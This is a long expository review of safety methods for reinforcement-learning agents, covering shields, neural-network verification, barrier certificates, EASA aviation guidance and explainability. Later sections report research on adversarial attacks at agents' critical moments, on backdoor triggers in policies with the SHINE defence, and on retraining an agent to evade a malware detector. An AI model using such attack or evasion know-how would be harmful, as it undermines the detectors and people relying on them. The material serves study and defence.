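*PROSH* uses learned cost estimates to check the agent's proposed mix of actions against a cost budget. If the mix would exceed the budget, the filter mixes in the action it estimates to be safest. With a limit of 2 per cent in the corridor, the robot would again take the short route in 40 per cent of runs.

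If the largest error in the cost estimates is Δ, the expected cost may exceed the starting budget by up to 2γΔ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.1, that is almost 20. The tests used limits of 5 or 10, so such a guarantee would be of little use. The paper also proves that the method can approach the best possible return only for environments without chance events.

Its test results were better than this bound suggests. Average cost stayed below the limit throughout training in two tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps in two circling tasks. In the Car version of a task with hazards around a goal, costs exceeded the limit when the variation between three training runs was included. The safest competing method, PPO-Saute, met the limit in that task but earned almost no reward.

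### Larger systems and physical robots

Exact shields remain limited to environments whose states a computer can list one by one. Heck and colleagues' largest model had 87,000 states. The Pacman task that Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall used had more than 100,000, even after they left out the coins. Each coin would double the number of states, because it can be present or collected, but coins don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. Leaving out details is safe only if they are irrelevant to safety. Omitting a puddle from a model of a warehouse, for example, could make the shield unsafe.

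Learned filters can handle much more complicated systems, including physical ones. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a filter that kept a four-legged robot with 36 state variables upright while people pulled hard on it. The researchers trained the filter against an adversary to help it cope with the worst disturbances, but this training does not prove that it can keep the robot upright under every pull.

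When a filter works from camera images, even defining the unsafe states is difficult, because nobody can easily write a formula for which images show a bag about to spill. One solution is to train a world model that compresses each image into a list of numbers, then train the filter on those numbers. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that filters trained only on "safe" or "unsafe" labels learn little about how close a safe state is to danger, so they can't compare actions until the last moment. In one example, such a filter prevented a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag.

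In the paper, training a smoother measure of danger lets the filter adjust an action slightly instead of handing control to a separate safety policy. On a physical Franka robot arm, the share of attempts that completed the task safely rose from 38 to 80 per cent. One attempt in five was still unsafe or incomplete.

### When the filter sees the wrong state

A filter that uses the same camera network as the policy can make the same mistake. If the network outputs a distance of 3 when the crate is at 1, the filter will look up the wrong row and allow the robot to go forward.

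Conformal prediction offers partial protection by turning a single estimate into a set of possible values. Suppose the true distance was within two squares of the network's estimate in 95 per cent of labelled test images. When the network estimates 3, the shield checks every distance from 1 to 5 and blocks going forward because the crate might be at 1. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses this approach to seek probabilistic guarantees over a limited number of steps. The number of steps matters because each one adds a chance that the set misses the true distance. If these chances are simply added, keeping the total below 1 per cent over 100 steps allows each step a chance of only 1 in 10,000. The test images must also resemble the images from actual use, so new lamps could invalidate the calculation.

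Sometimes the sensor works as designed but cannot show the whole state. In the corridor that may contain a glass pane, a shield with a limit of 5 per cent could make the robot wait for a third clear reading, which lowers the probability of a pane from about 6 to 3 per cent. But the shield must then track a probability as well as a position, which makes the calculation much larger. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the probabilities in the partially observable model are known only as ranges.

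A filter can also be less cautious if it plans for information it will get later. A car that doesn't know whether another driver will give way could brake for the worst case, or slow down slightly and watch what the driver does. The overview describes a filter that accounts for such future observations. It reduced unnecessary caution in driving scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

### Too much caution, and no safe action

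A robot may have a perfect safety record only because the filter never let the policy control it. Goodall and Belardinelli's filter replaced the policy's action at every step of the Hopper task because its simple backup controller could guarantee safety only in a small region. The robot earned all 1,000 points available for staying upright and none for moving forward. A better backup controller would help, but the researchers say that finding a large enough safe region for such robots remains an open problem.

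A filter can also hide a dangerous policy. During training, it may have the same effect as the technician who caught the robot before each collision. Goodall and Belardinelli counter this by ending simulated practice runs at the first unsafe step and giving no reward afterwards. The policies they trained were still unsafe without the filter, so switching it off to make such a robot faster would leave the robot running an unsafe policy.

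Sometimes no safe action is left. If a person steps out 6 m in front of a robot travelling at 10 m/s, the robot will hit them at about 6 m/s even if it brakes fully on a dry floor. When the budget is exhausted, *PROSH* chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost. Goodall and Belardinelli's filter hands control to the backup, which may no longer be able to prevent a collision.

A correctly built shield prevents this within its model by acting earlier. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that an agent that has obeyed their shield always has another permitted choice, but the proof covers only events that the model includes. To cover people behind shelves, the designer would have to assume that someone might step out at any moment. If a person could appear 1 m ahead, the robot could pass the shelves at no more than 3.2 m/s on a dry floor, or 2.2 m/s on a slippery one.

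## Can a trained policy be proved safe before it is used?

A shield checks each action while the robot is working. Before the robot goes near anyone, a developer may want to know whether any input would make the trained network choose a dangerous action. Testing can't rule this out, since even three million runs without a crash only put a limit on the crash rate. Verification sometimes can, because it checks a whole range of inputs at once. It works best for a single decision by a fairly small network and is much harder for an entire run.

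### Checking a single decision

The simplest kind of verification ignores everything that happens after the action. The developer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that the network f satisfies

f(x) is not in Y, for every x in X

An input in X whose output falls in Y is a counterexample. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that measures distances with lasers and can go forward, left or right. X contains all readings within a small error of those for an obstacle straight ahead. The robot must not choose "forward" for any of them, so Y contains every output that scores "forward" highest.

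A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" can be sound, but it isn't complete.

A small example shows how a proof works. Let x be a sensor reading, scaled so that the range from −1 to 1 covers everything the sensor might report when the crate is one square away. The robot turns if the turn score is higher than the forward score, and the difference between them is

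m(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

As before, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The robot always turns if m(x) is above 0 for every x from −1 to 1.

The crudest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each part of the formula and then combines the ranges. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference m lies between 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9 and 2 − 0 + 0.1 = 2.1. Because this range includes negative numbers, the method can't rule out a negative m. It doesn't provide a counterexample either, because m could only reach −0.9 if x were −1 in the first term and 1 in the second, and x has the same value in both.

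Splitting the range at x = 0 removes most of this confusion:

| Range of x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Bounds on m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 2.1 |

Both lower bounds are 0.1, so the robot turns for every reading in X. The upper bound of 2.1 is still too high, since m is exactly 1.1 throughout that half, but the proof needs only the lower bound. Researchers call this splitting and bounding again "branch and bound".

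A better bound makes the split unnecessary. On this range x + 1 is never negative, so the first term is simply x + 1. The second term never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2. Therefore

m(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.1 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.1 ≥ 0.1

This works because the calculation keeps x as a variable, so x can't take two values at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound. It came first among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

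### Why the splits multiply

In the example, only one ReLU could switch between zero and non-zero within the range, so one split was enough. If n units can switch, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. The small camera network from earlier has 50 middle units, so it has up to about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a program that checked a million per second would need about 36 years to check them all. Splitting the inputs instead is no better in the worst case, because halving the range of each of the 100 pixels produces 2¹⁰⁰ boxes.

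Verifiers rarely have to check all of these. They stop exploring a branch once its bounds settle the question, and if X is small, most units may be unable to switch. The number of units that can switch therefore often predicts difficulty better than the size of the network.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of this kind is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every such question in polynomial time. This result concerns the worst case over all networks and properties, so a particular robot's network may still be easy to verify. It also does not rule out fast methods that are sound but sometimes return "unknown". Computing interval bounds, for instance, takes little more work than running the network twice. Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight.

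Even for a hard problem, a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it once, but there is generally no quick way to check a claim that no counterexample exists. The competition's rules use this difference to settle disagreements between tools. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so the tool that reports a violation must supply an input that produces it. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty.

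### Following the robot through a run

A policy can make a safe decision at one step and still reach an unsafe state later, so multi-step verification analyzes the policy and the environment together. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and calculates every action the policy could take in them and every state those actions could lead to. It then repeats the calculation from the new states for each later step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that many steps from any of the starting states.

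Suppose the robot measures its distance d from the crate in metres, and should stop 1 m short of it. At each step its network moves it half of the remaining way, so

movement = 0.5(d − 1), and the next distance is d − movement

The robot starts between 2 and 4 m from the crate. If the verifier calculates one interval for the distance, another for the movement, and then subtracts them, the result soon becomes useless:

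| Steps taken | True range of d | Range from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 to 1.75 | −0.75 to 3.75 |

After two steps, the calculated range includes a collision, although the robot never comes closer than 1 m. As in the single-decision example, the intervals wrongly allow a robot 2 m away to move as far as one 4 m away. Each step starts from the inflated range of the step before, so the calculated range grows by half every time while the true range shrinks by half. After ten steps, the calculated range is about 115 m wide and the true one is 2 mm wide.

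Keeping the link between distance and movement fixes this case completely, because the next distance is then 0.5d + 0.5. A real network is nonlinear, so a verifier has to enclose it between linear bounds, which adds some error at each step. Marzari and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Everett and colleagues that uses such bounds. The bounds still loosen as the horizon grows, and the method has to split the starting region to tighten them.

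That splitting takes a lot of computation when there are several variables. To keep the crude intervals above less than 1 m wide after ten steps, a developer would need to split the starting range into about 116 pieces. With four variables that behaved the same way, there would be 116⁴ pieces, or about 180 million.

### Requirements about order and time

"Never collide" is one of the simplest requirements for a run. Others concern the order of events, such as waiting until a person has passed or returning to the dock repeatedly. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express these by adding the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is busy,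 and visit the break room at least once. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and quantities, so it can require a robot to stop within five seconds and stay half a metre from a shelf. It also measures by how much a run met or missed the requirement.

To check an LTL requirement, the verifier translates it into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the robot's progress by changing state as events occur. The rule about the two offices needs an automaton with three states. The verifier then must examine every combination of environment state and automaton state.

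An automaton with three states adds little work, but other requirements need many more states. One example is the probability that the robot collects ten parcels, in any order, before it docks. The automaton has to track which parcels the robot already has, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A warehouse model with 10,000 states then grows to about 10 million. Marzari and colleagues note that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original, which rules out formal verification for many policies with long runs or many state variables.

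### Certificates for all time

Calculating reachable states one step at a time covers only a fixed number of steps. A certificate can cover an unlimited number. The barrier functions used in run-time filters can also prove a fixed policy safe, provided that the function h meets three conditions:

1. It is zero or positive in every starting state.
2. It is negative in every unsafe state.
3. If it is zero or positive in the current state, it is also zero or positive in the state to which the policy leads.

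For the robot that stops 1 m short of the crate, h = d − 0.5 works. At the start, h is at least 1.5, and at a collision, where d is 0, it is negative. If d is at least 0.5, the next distance is at least 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, so h stays positive. This proves that the robot never hits the crate, which could not be proved for even two steps using the separate intervals.

A Lyapunov function can prove that the robot also gets to its stopping point. The function must be zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Here the distance from the stopping point, |d − 1|, is such a function because it halves at every step.

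A suitable formula for a complicated robot is too hard to guess, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. Good results on sampled states don't prove that the conditions hold between the samples, so the certificate also needs verification. The third condition covers only one step, which avoids the errors that build up over time. But the verifier must handle the policy, the dynamics and the certificate together, across the whole region where the robot may operate. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification instead of removing it. Still, the α,β-CROWN team says in its entry in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique can cut problem size and total running time by more than half when it verifies neural Lyapunov functions.

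A failed certificate doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. Suppose the robot may slide up to 0.3 m further than intended at each step. From a distance of 0.5 m, it could then end up at 0.45 m, which breaks the third condition for h = d − 0.5. The function h = d − 0.3 still works, since the next distance from 0.3 m is at least 0.35 m. Here the developer only needed a different certificate, but when a search for one fails, the developer may not be able to tell whether the policy or the search is at fault.

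### Finding where a policy fails

A single counterexample from a verifier doesn't show how much of the input range is unsafe. The policy might fail for one combination of readings or for a tenth of them. Some methods therefore try to find every unsafe input in X. This is a counting problem, and Marzari and colleagues describe the exact version as #P-hard, a class thought to be harder than NP.

The survey compares an exact method with approximate ones. The approximate method PREMAP uses linear bounds, while RF-ProVe adds random sampling and gives only probabilistic guarantees. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and in Dubins rejoin one aircraft has to join another in formation.

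| Task | Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Approximation error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
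| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

The approximate methods were hundreds or thousands of times faster on VCAS, but they missed about a quarter of the unsafe region in CartPole and LunarLander. A developer therefore can't assume that everything outside the regions these methods found is safe. The results are more useful for choosing where to train the policy further or where to add a filter.

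Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, used such a map to build a filter for a simulated aquatic drone. They searched the policy for unsafe regions in advance, then added a barrier-function layer that kept the drone out of them. A policy trained with PPO collided in 11.2 per cent of runs without the layer and in none with it, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 84.2 to 87 per cent. The layer also steers the drone around obstacles it detects on the way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the map.

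Other methods bound the probability of an unsafe action across X. Such a bound, like a clean test record, may be good enough for random sensor noise, but it is poor evidence that the policy is secure against an attacker.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent network's action depends on its memory as well as its current input, so a verifier has to consider every hidden state (the list of numbers in memory) that the network could have at that point. If the verifier only tracks a separate range for each number, it also includes states that the network can't reach. For example, when two memory units always rise and fall together, separate ranges still allow one to be high while the other is low. The verifier may then report a violation that no sequence of events could produce.

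*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) addresses this with RNN-ProVe. The method records the hidden states that the policy produces during training and uses them to train a classifier to predict whether a hidden state could arise in a given situation. It then draws hidden states at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how often the policy chooses an undesired action.

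They tested RNN-ProVe on robots that had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The table compares it with random sampling without the classifier, and with a slower baseline that uses the same classifier but calculates the share of unsafe hidden states exactly. RNN-ProVe and random sampling each drew a million hidden states, and RNN-ProVe's margins of error hold with 99 per cent confidence.

| Grid | Memory units | Baseline | RNN-ProVe | Sampling without the classifier |
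|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 in 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 in 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | No result in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 in 0.02 s | 4.94% |

On the smallest grid, most of the violations found without the classifier were false alarms. The 8 × 8 result is more worrying, because those policies had performed well in training but chose an undesired action in about 13 per cent of the hidden states judged possible.

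On the largest grid, the estimate is 0.79 per cent, but with its margin of error the true figure could be as high as 3.4 per cent. More samples would reduce the margin only a little, because it includes the classifier's error rate, which was 1.64 per cent on that grid, and can't fall below that without a better classifier. The guarantee also depends on how well training covered the possible histories, since the classifier may wrongly reject a hidden state produced by a sequence of events unlike any in training. The percentages are shares of hidden states, not crash rates, so a history that occurs every day may count for no more than one that occurs once a year.

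The method also works for teams. In a task where two agents push a box together, it estimated violation rates of 1.18 per cent on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.73 per cent on a 20 × 20 grid. The largest of these policies had 32 memory units. So far the method handles only environments with discrete states, actions and observations.

### The size of current problems

Most of the progress has been on single decisions. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, ranging from aircraft collision avoidance to classifying photographs. The time limits within a set could total at most six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes per problem in a set of 100. Teams could choose a machine with 64 processor cores or one with a graphics processor. The problems concerned a network's output for a range of inputs, not a robot's behavior over a whole run, so a high placing is no evidence that a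 tool could verify a whole run.

The reinforcement learning policies in the survey's comparison are small, fully connected ReLU networks for tasks such as CartPole, whose state has four numbers, and LunarLander, whose state has eight. Verifying a policy that takes an Atari image of 100,800 numbers as input is a much larger problem. Many tools performed about equally well on the standard aircraft benchmark, ACAS Xu. On the reinforcement learning tasks, tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

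Multi-step verification has no standard benchmark, so nobody can give a single figure for the longest run or the largest policy that current tools can handle. The cart-pole proof by Bastani and colleagues covered ten steps, whereas a warehouse run might take a thousand.

Transformers and systems with several agents are harder to verify than their size alone would suggest. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use operations that are not made of straight-line pieces, and they take in histories of varying length. Marzari and colleagues say that existing methods struggle with both. Verifying several agents separately keeps the work manageable but may miss dangers that arise from their interaction. For example, two robots that each obey the rule "never enter an occupied aisle" can still collide if they enter an empty aisle from opposite ends at the same moment.

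### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs in X. For a distance sensor, X can be a simple range. For a camera, a developer would like X to be "every image with a person ahead", but nobody can write that set as a formula. The usual substitute is one photograph plus all images in which each pixel differs from it by at most a small amount. If the person takes one step to the left, many pixels change by more than this amount, and the new image falls outside X.

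The stated property may also be the wrong one. A robot that never moves satisfies "never collide", so the developer would also have to require that it eventually reach the dock. Someone could prove that the CoinRun agent never falls into a pit, and it would still run past the coin. A formal requirement about the coin would expose that fault, but only if somebody had thought to write one. Small errors in a definition matter too. The certificate h = d − 0.5 guarantees that the sensor stays at least 0.5 m from the crate. If the sensor sits in the middle of a robot 1.2 m long, the front would hit the crate before the sensor got that close.

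The dynamics are a third assumption. The same certificate holds for slides of up to 0.25 m per step. If spilled oil makes the robot slide 0.6 m further than intended at every step, a robot that starts 2 m from the crate will hit it on the fourth step. The proof is still correct, but it assumes smaller slides. Developers can prove the property for a range of possible slides instead of one, as robust shields do with transition probabilities. Marzari and colleagues list doing this tractably among the field's open problems.

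Even the network in the proof may differ slightly from the one in the robot. Computers round numbers, so a tiny score difference that is positive in exact arithmetic may come out as zero or negative. Some verifiers allow for this, including PyRAT, which came third in the competition. Any further training changes the weights, so the developer has to repeat the proof.

### Aviation certification

Aviation regulators have long required evidence about software before it flies, so their guidance helps show whether such proofs would be enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for much more than a proof about a network. The March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which gives guidance for supervised learning, also covers data, explanations for users, human factors and recording what the system does in service. EASA accepts that developers may not always be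 able to open the "black box", and asks them to reduce the risk that remains.

That issue did not cover reinforcement learning, which EASA left for a later update. Even for the methods it did cover, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning only outside the most critical software categories, and unsupervised learning only in a low-criticality one. The guidance fits reinforcement learning awkwardly because much of it concerns whether the training data are correct and representative, whereas a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data.

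In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning, and invited comments until 12 August. The draft also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still called this issue "proposed" and listed reinforcement learning among emerging technologies.

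The formal rules are less developed. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) reports that these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements. As of September 2026, a company seeking to certify a policy trained by reinforcement learning could therefore consult a draft but had no settled European standard to meet.

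## Does understanding a policy help to make it safe?

A shield can block a network's dangerous actions, and a verifier can sometimes prove that a network is safe, even if nobody understands why the network acts as it does. Understanding could still help people find faults, repair them and judge whether a guarantee rests on the right assumptions, but few experiments have tested how much it helps.

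### Readable and safe are different properties

All four combinations of the two properties can occur in the corridor, as these robots show:

| Controller | Readable? | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule "turn at distance 1, otherwise go forward", on a wet floor | Yes | No | A slip at distance 2 carries the robot into the crate |
| The five-leaf tree that also checks for people and wet floors | Yes | Yes | The robot waits at distance 2 until the floor dries |
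| A camera network with a shield | No | Yes | The shield blocks every move that could cause a crash |
| The same network without the shield | No | No | The network goes forward when the crate stands in shadow |

If the wheels slip in 5 per cent of moves, the first robot crashes in 4.75 per cent of its runs. Anyone can read its rule in a few seconds, but the danger comes from the floor, which is not part of the rule. The two safe robots also depend on assumptions, such as accurate sensors and slips of no more than two squares.

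The readable rule is easier to repair. An engineer who knows about the wet floor can add a question to the tree and see exactly which decisions change. Retraining the camera network may fix the problem with the shadow but create a new fault elsewhere.

### What has to go right

An explanation leads to a safer policy only if it matches what the policy does and covers the rare states where the policy is dangerous. Somebody then has to recognise the fault, and the repair has to work in conditions other than the ones that revealed it. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the explanation produces a lasting repair for only 41 per cent of faults.

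Bastani and colleagues' repair of the toy Pong tree met all these conditions, but largely because they also had a verifier, which most explanation methods lack. The verifier found the rare failure near the edge of the screen and then checked the repaired tree over a whole range of starting positions.

### Risk estimates in xSRL

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, a paper from the 2025 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, propose that safety can be a product of explainability. Their method combines explanations of single actions with a map of the whole policy. For a single action, it gives two numbers, the expected future reward and the expected future cost of safety violations:

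Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c₀ is the cost of the current step, c₁ the cost of the next, and so on. A separate network learns to estimate this sum from the finished policy's behaviour, so the method does not need the policy's weights.

The map comes from CAPS, an earlier method by members of the same team. CAPS groups similar states into clusters and labels each cluster in English, using phrases the user supplies. It draws arrows between the clusters to show the agent's actions and their probabilities. xSRL adds the average reward and risk estimates to each cluster. Averaging keeps the map small but can hide a dangerous state. If nine states in a cluster have a risk of 0 and one has a risk of 0.5, the map shows 0.05.

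To look for weaknesses, Shefin and colleagues record 500 episodes and pick out the states whose estimated risk is above a threshold. They then run the agent for another 500 episodes. In some of the risky states, they force it to take harmful actions chosen by a policy trained to cause violations. A developer can compare the maps from before and during the attack. The search starts from recorded behaviour, so it may miss rare situations.

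The repair is a run-time filter. When the estimated risk of an action exceeds a limit, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead, and the original policy needs no retraining. The researchers tested safety policies from two earlier methods, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, as well as SQRL, which trains one agent for both the task and safety.

The experiments used two simulated tasks, Navigation 2 and Maze, in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting anything. They measured safety directly, as the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acted safely. The attack reduced the unprotected agent's safety by about 72 per cent when it affected half of the targeted states, but had little effect on the agent with the AdvExRL filter.

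This is good evidence that the filter worked in simulation, but weaker evidence that explanation made the agent safer. The filter uses the risk estimates automatically and would work just as well if nobody looked at the map. The attacking policy also came from AdvExRL, whose safety policy learns to act as differently as possible from an adversary. The best filter may therefore have had an advantage against this attack.

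The maps themselves were not very faithful. Shefin and colleagues checked them over about 2,000 steps for each agent:

| Agent | Actions the map predicted correctly | Error in risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no attack | 63.4% | 44.5% |
| Unprotected, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% |
| With AdvExRL filter | 34.25% | 33.2% |
| With RRL-MF filter | 31.7% | 48.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% |

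The paper's introduction reports an error below 33.5 per cent in the risk estimates, but only one of the five agents has an error that low. For the protected agents, the map predicted about one action in three.

### Can people spot the safer agent?

Shefin and colleagues also tested whether their explanations helped people. They recruited 270 participants, 30 for each combination of three protected agents and three explanation types. One type showed only the reward and risk estimates for particular states, another showed only the CAPS map, and the third, xSRL, combined the two. All participants watched videos of the agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with protection. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

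| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.14% | 68.88% |
| Map only | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.37% | 77.4% |

Adding risk estimates to the map made no difference for the unprotected agents, for which recognising danger matters most. For protected agents the gain was 3.7 percentage points. The gain may have been larger, because the paper's separate results for the three agents average 64.5 per cent for the map alone, not 73.7.

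Participants also had to choose the safer of two agents, only one of which had protection. With the AdvExRL agent, 25 of the 30 people who saw only the map chose correctly, compared with 21 of 30 who saw xSRL and 12 of 30 who saw only the estimates. For the other two agents, the map and xSRL did about equally well. The researchers suggest that the maps helped because they showed whether the agent reached its goal, but a developer approving a new robot needs to recognise the danger before the robot fails.

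### Training again from the critical moments

Another approach uses explanations to decide where an agent needs more practice. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, that can replace the agent's action with a random one. The mask learns to replace as many actions as possible without changing the agent's total reward. The critical steps are those where it leaves the agent in control.

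In the corridor, replacing the action once at distance 3 makes the robot turn and waste a step, which lowers its return from 8.1 to 7.29. At distance 1, the replacement sends the robot into the crate, and the value falls from 10 to 0. The mask would therefore learn not to replace the action on the last square. But like reward decomposition, the mask can't reveal a harm that the reward leaves out.

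In a survey of 41 people, 71 per cent preferred StateMask's explanations to those of three rival methods when the agent played well, and 59 per cent did when it played less well. Participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, so the survey did not test whether they could find a fault in the agent.

To repair an agent, Cheng and colleagues restarted recorded games at the critical steps and continued training from there. They also used these steps to attack the agent, interfering with 10 per cent of its moves. The table gives the change in the agent's win rate in percentage points.

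| Game | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | +1.87 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (a simulated wrestling game) | −35.9 | +2.42 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | +2.40 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −29.9 | +0.47 |

The explanations were far more useful for breaking the agents than for repairing them, although some agents may have had little room to improve. None of these results measures safety, because a win rate doesn't show how an agent wins.

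Their later method, described by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, addresses a weakness of this repair. An agent that always restarts at critical states can become good at those states and forget how to reach them. RICE therefore draws its starting states from a mixture:

μ(s) = βd(s) + (1 − β)ρ(s)

Here d is the distribution of critical states, ρ is the ordinary distribution of starting states, and β sets the balance between them. Starting a quarter or a half of the runs from critical states usually worked best. RICE also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and the bonus shrinks as those states become familiar.

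The table shows the average final reward in five of the eight tasks. For malware, it gives the percentage of attempts that evaded a detector.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical states only | RICE | RICE with random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,139 | 2,132 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 16.56 | 15.09 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −20.02 | −25.94 |
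| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 17.03 | 11.72 |
| Malware | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 57.5 | 48.6 |

The last column shows results with randomly chosen states in place of the critical ones, which tests whether the explanation itself matters. The explanation mattered a lot in driving and network defence but hardly at all in HalfCheetah. Training from critical states alone made the driving and network-defence agents worse than before.

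The malware task shows why. In one test, the original agent evaded the detector in 33.8 per cent of 500 runs. After retraining from critical states only, it succeeded in 50.8 per cent of runs that began in those states but only 36.2 per cent of ordinary runs. Retraining from a mixture of critical and ordinary starting states raised the ordinary figure to 58.4 per cent, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2 per cent.

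Only some of these rewards are closely related to safety. The driving reward penalises collisions and leaving the road, but it also rewards progress and speed. Cheng and colleagues show one journey in which the retrained car avoids a collision, but they give no collision rate. The network-defence reward is closer to a measure of harm, because the agent loses points while an intruder has administrator access, though it also loses points for restoring a machine. RICE reduced the total losses by about 15 per cent.

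RICE's theoretical guarantee also concerns return, and it assumes that the original policy visits every state the best policy would visit. RICE did not work well on a MountainCar agent that rarely left its starting area, which violated this assumption. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. In the simulator, an agent could practise the moment before a collision thousands of times, which a real robot could not safely do.

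### A reward fault that an explanation exposed

Cheng and colleagues also found a fault themselves in the malware task. The agent kept choosing the same file-compression action several times in a row. It received a similar reward each time, but the mask rated only the first use as important. This mismatch led them to examine the reward.

The reward compared the detector's current score with its score at the start. If the score began at 0.9 and compression lowered it to 0.6, the agent earned 0.3. If it then compressed the file again and nothing changed, it earned another 0.3. The researchers changed the reward to compare each score with the previous one, so that the second compression would earn nothing. They also tripled the intermediate rewards. After training with the new reward, the agent evaded the detector in 72 per cent of runs, up from 42.2 per cent.

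Here people did learn something from an explanation and used it to repair a system. They made two changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Better debugging makes an agent safer only if the agent's goal is safe, and this repair made the agent better at hiding malware. The researchers justify this as a way to test and strengthen defences.

### Security, and the missing comparison

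Knowing an agent's critical moments can help a defender as well as an attacker. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a defence for the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, where an opponent can win by pretending to fall over. Guo and colleagues compared lost and won games to find the moments when this behaviour misled the agent, then hid the opponent from the agent at those moments. The agent's win rate rose significantly.

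The survey also describes SHINE, which protects agents from backdoors, hidden triggers that make a policy misbehave. SHINE looks for states where a trigger is probably active, isolates the features they share, and retrains the policy to ignore them. This addresses an agent's security more directly than raising its score would. However, the survey concludes that more faithful explanations make attacks more effective, so publishing a tool that explains a robot's policy could help someone sabotage the robot.

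In most of these experiments, a program used the explanation. These results show that estimates of risk or importance can improve filtering, training and defence even if no person understands the policy. There is less evidence that human understanding helps. People repaired the Pong tree and the malware reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues used their account of the Sokoban network to make it work on larger boards, although that repair improved a skill and did not test safety.

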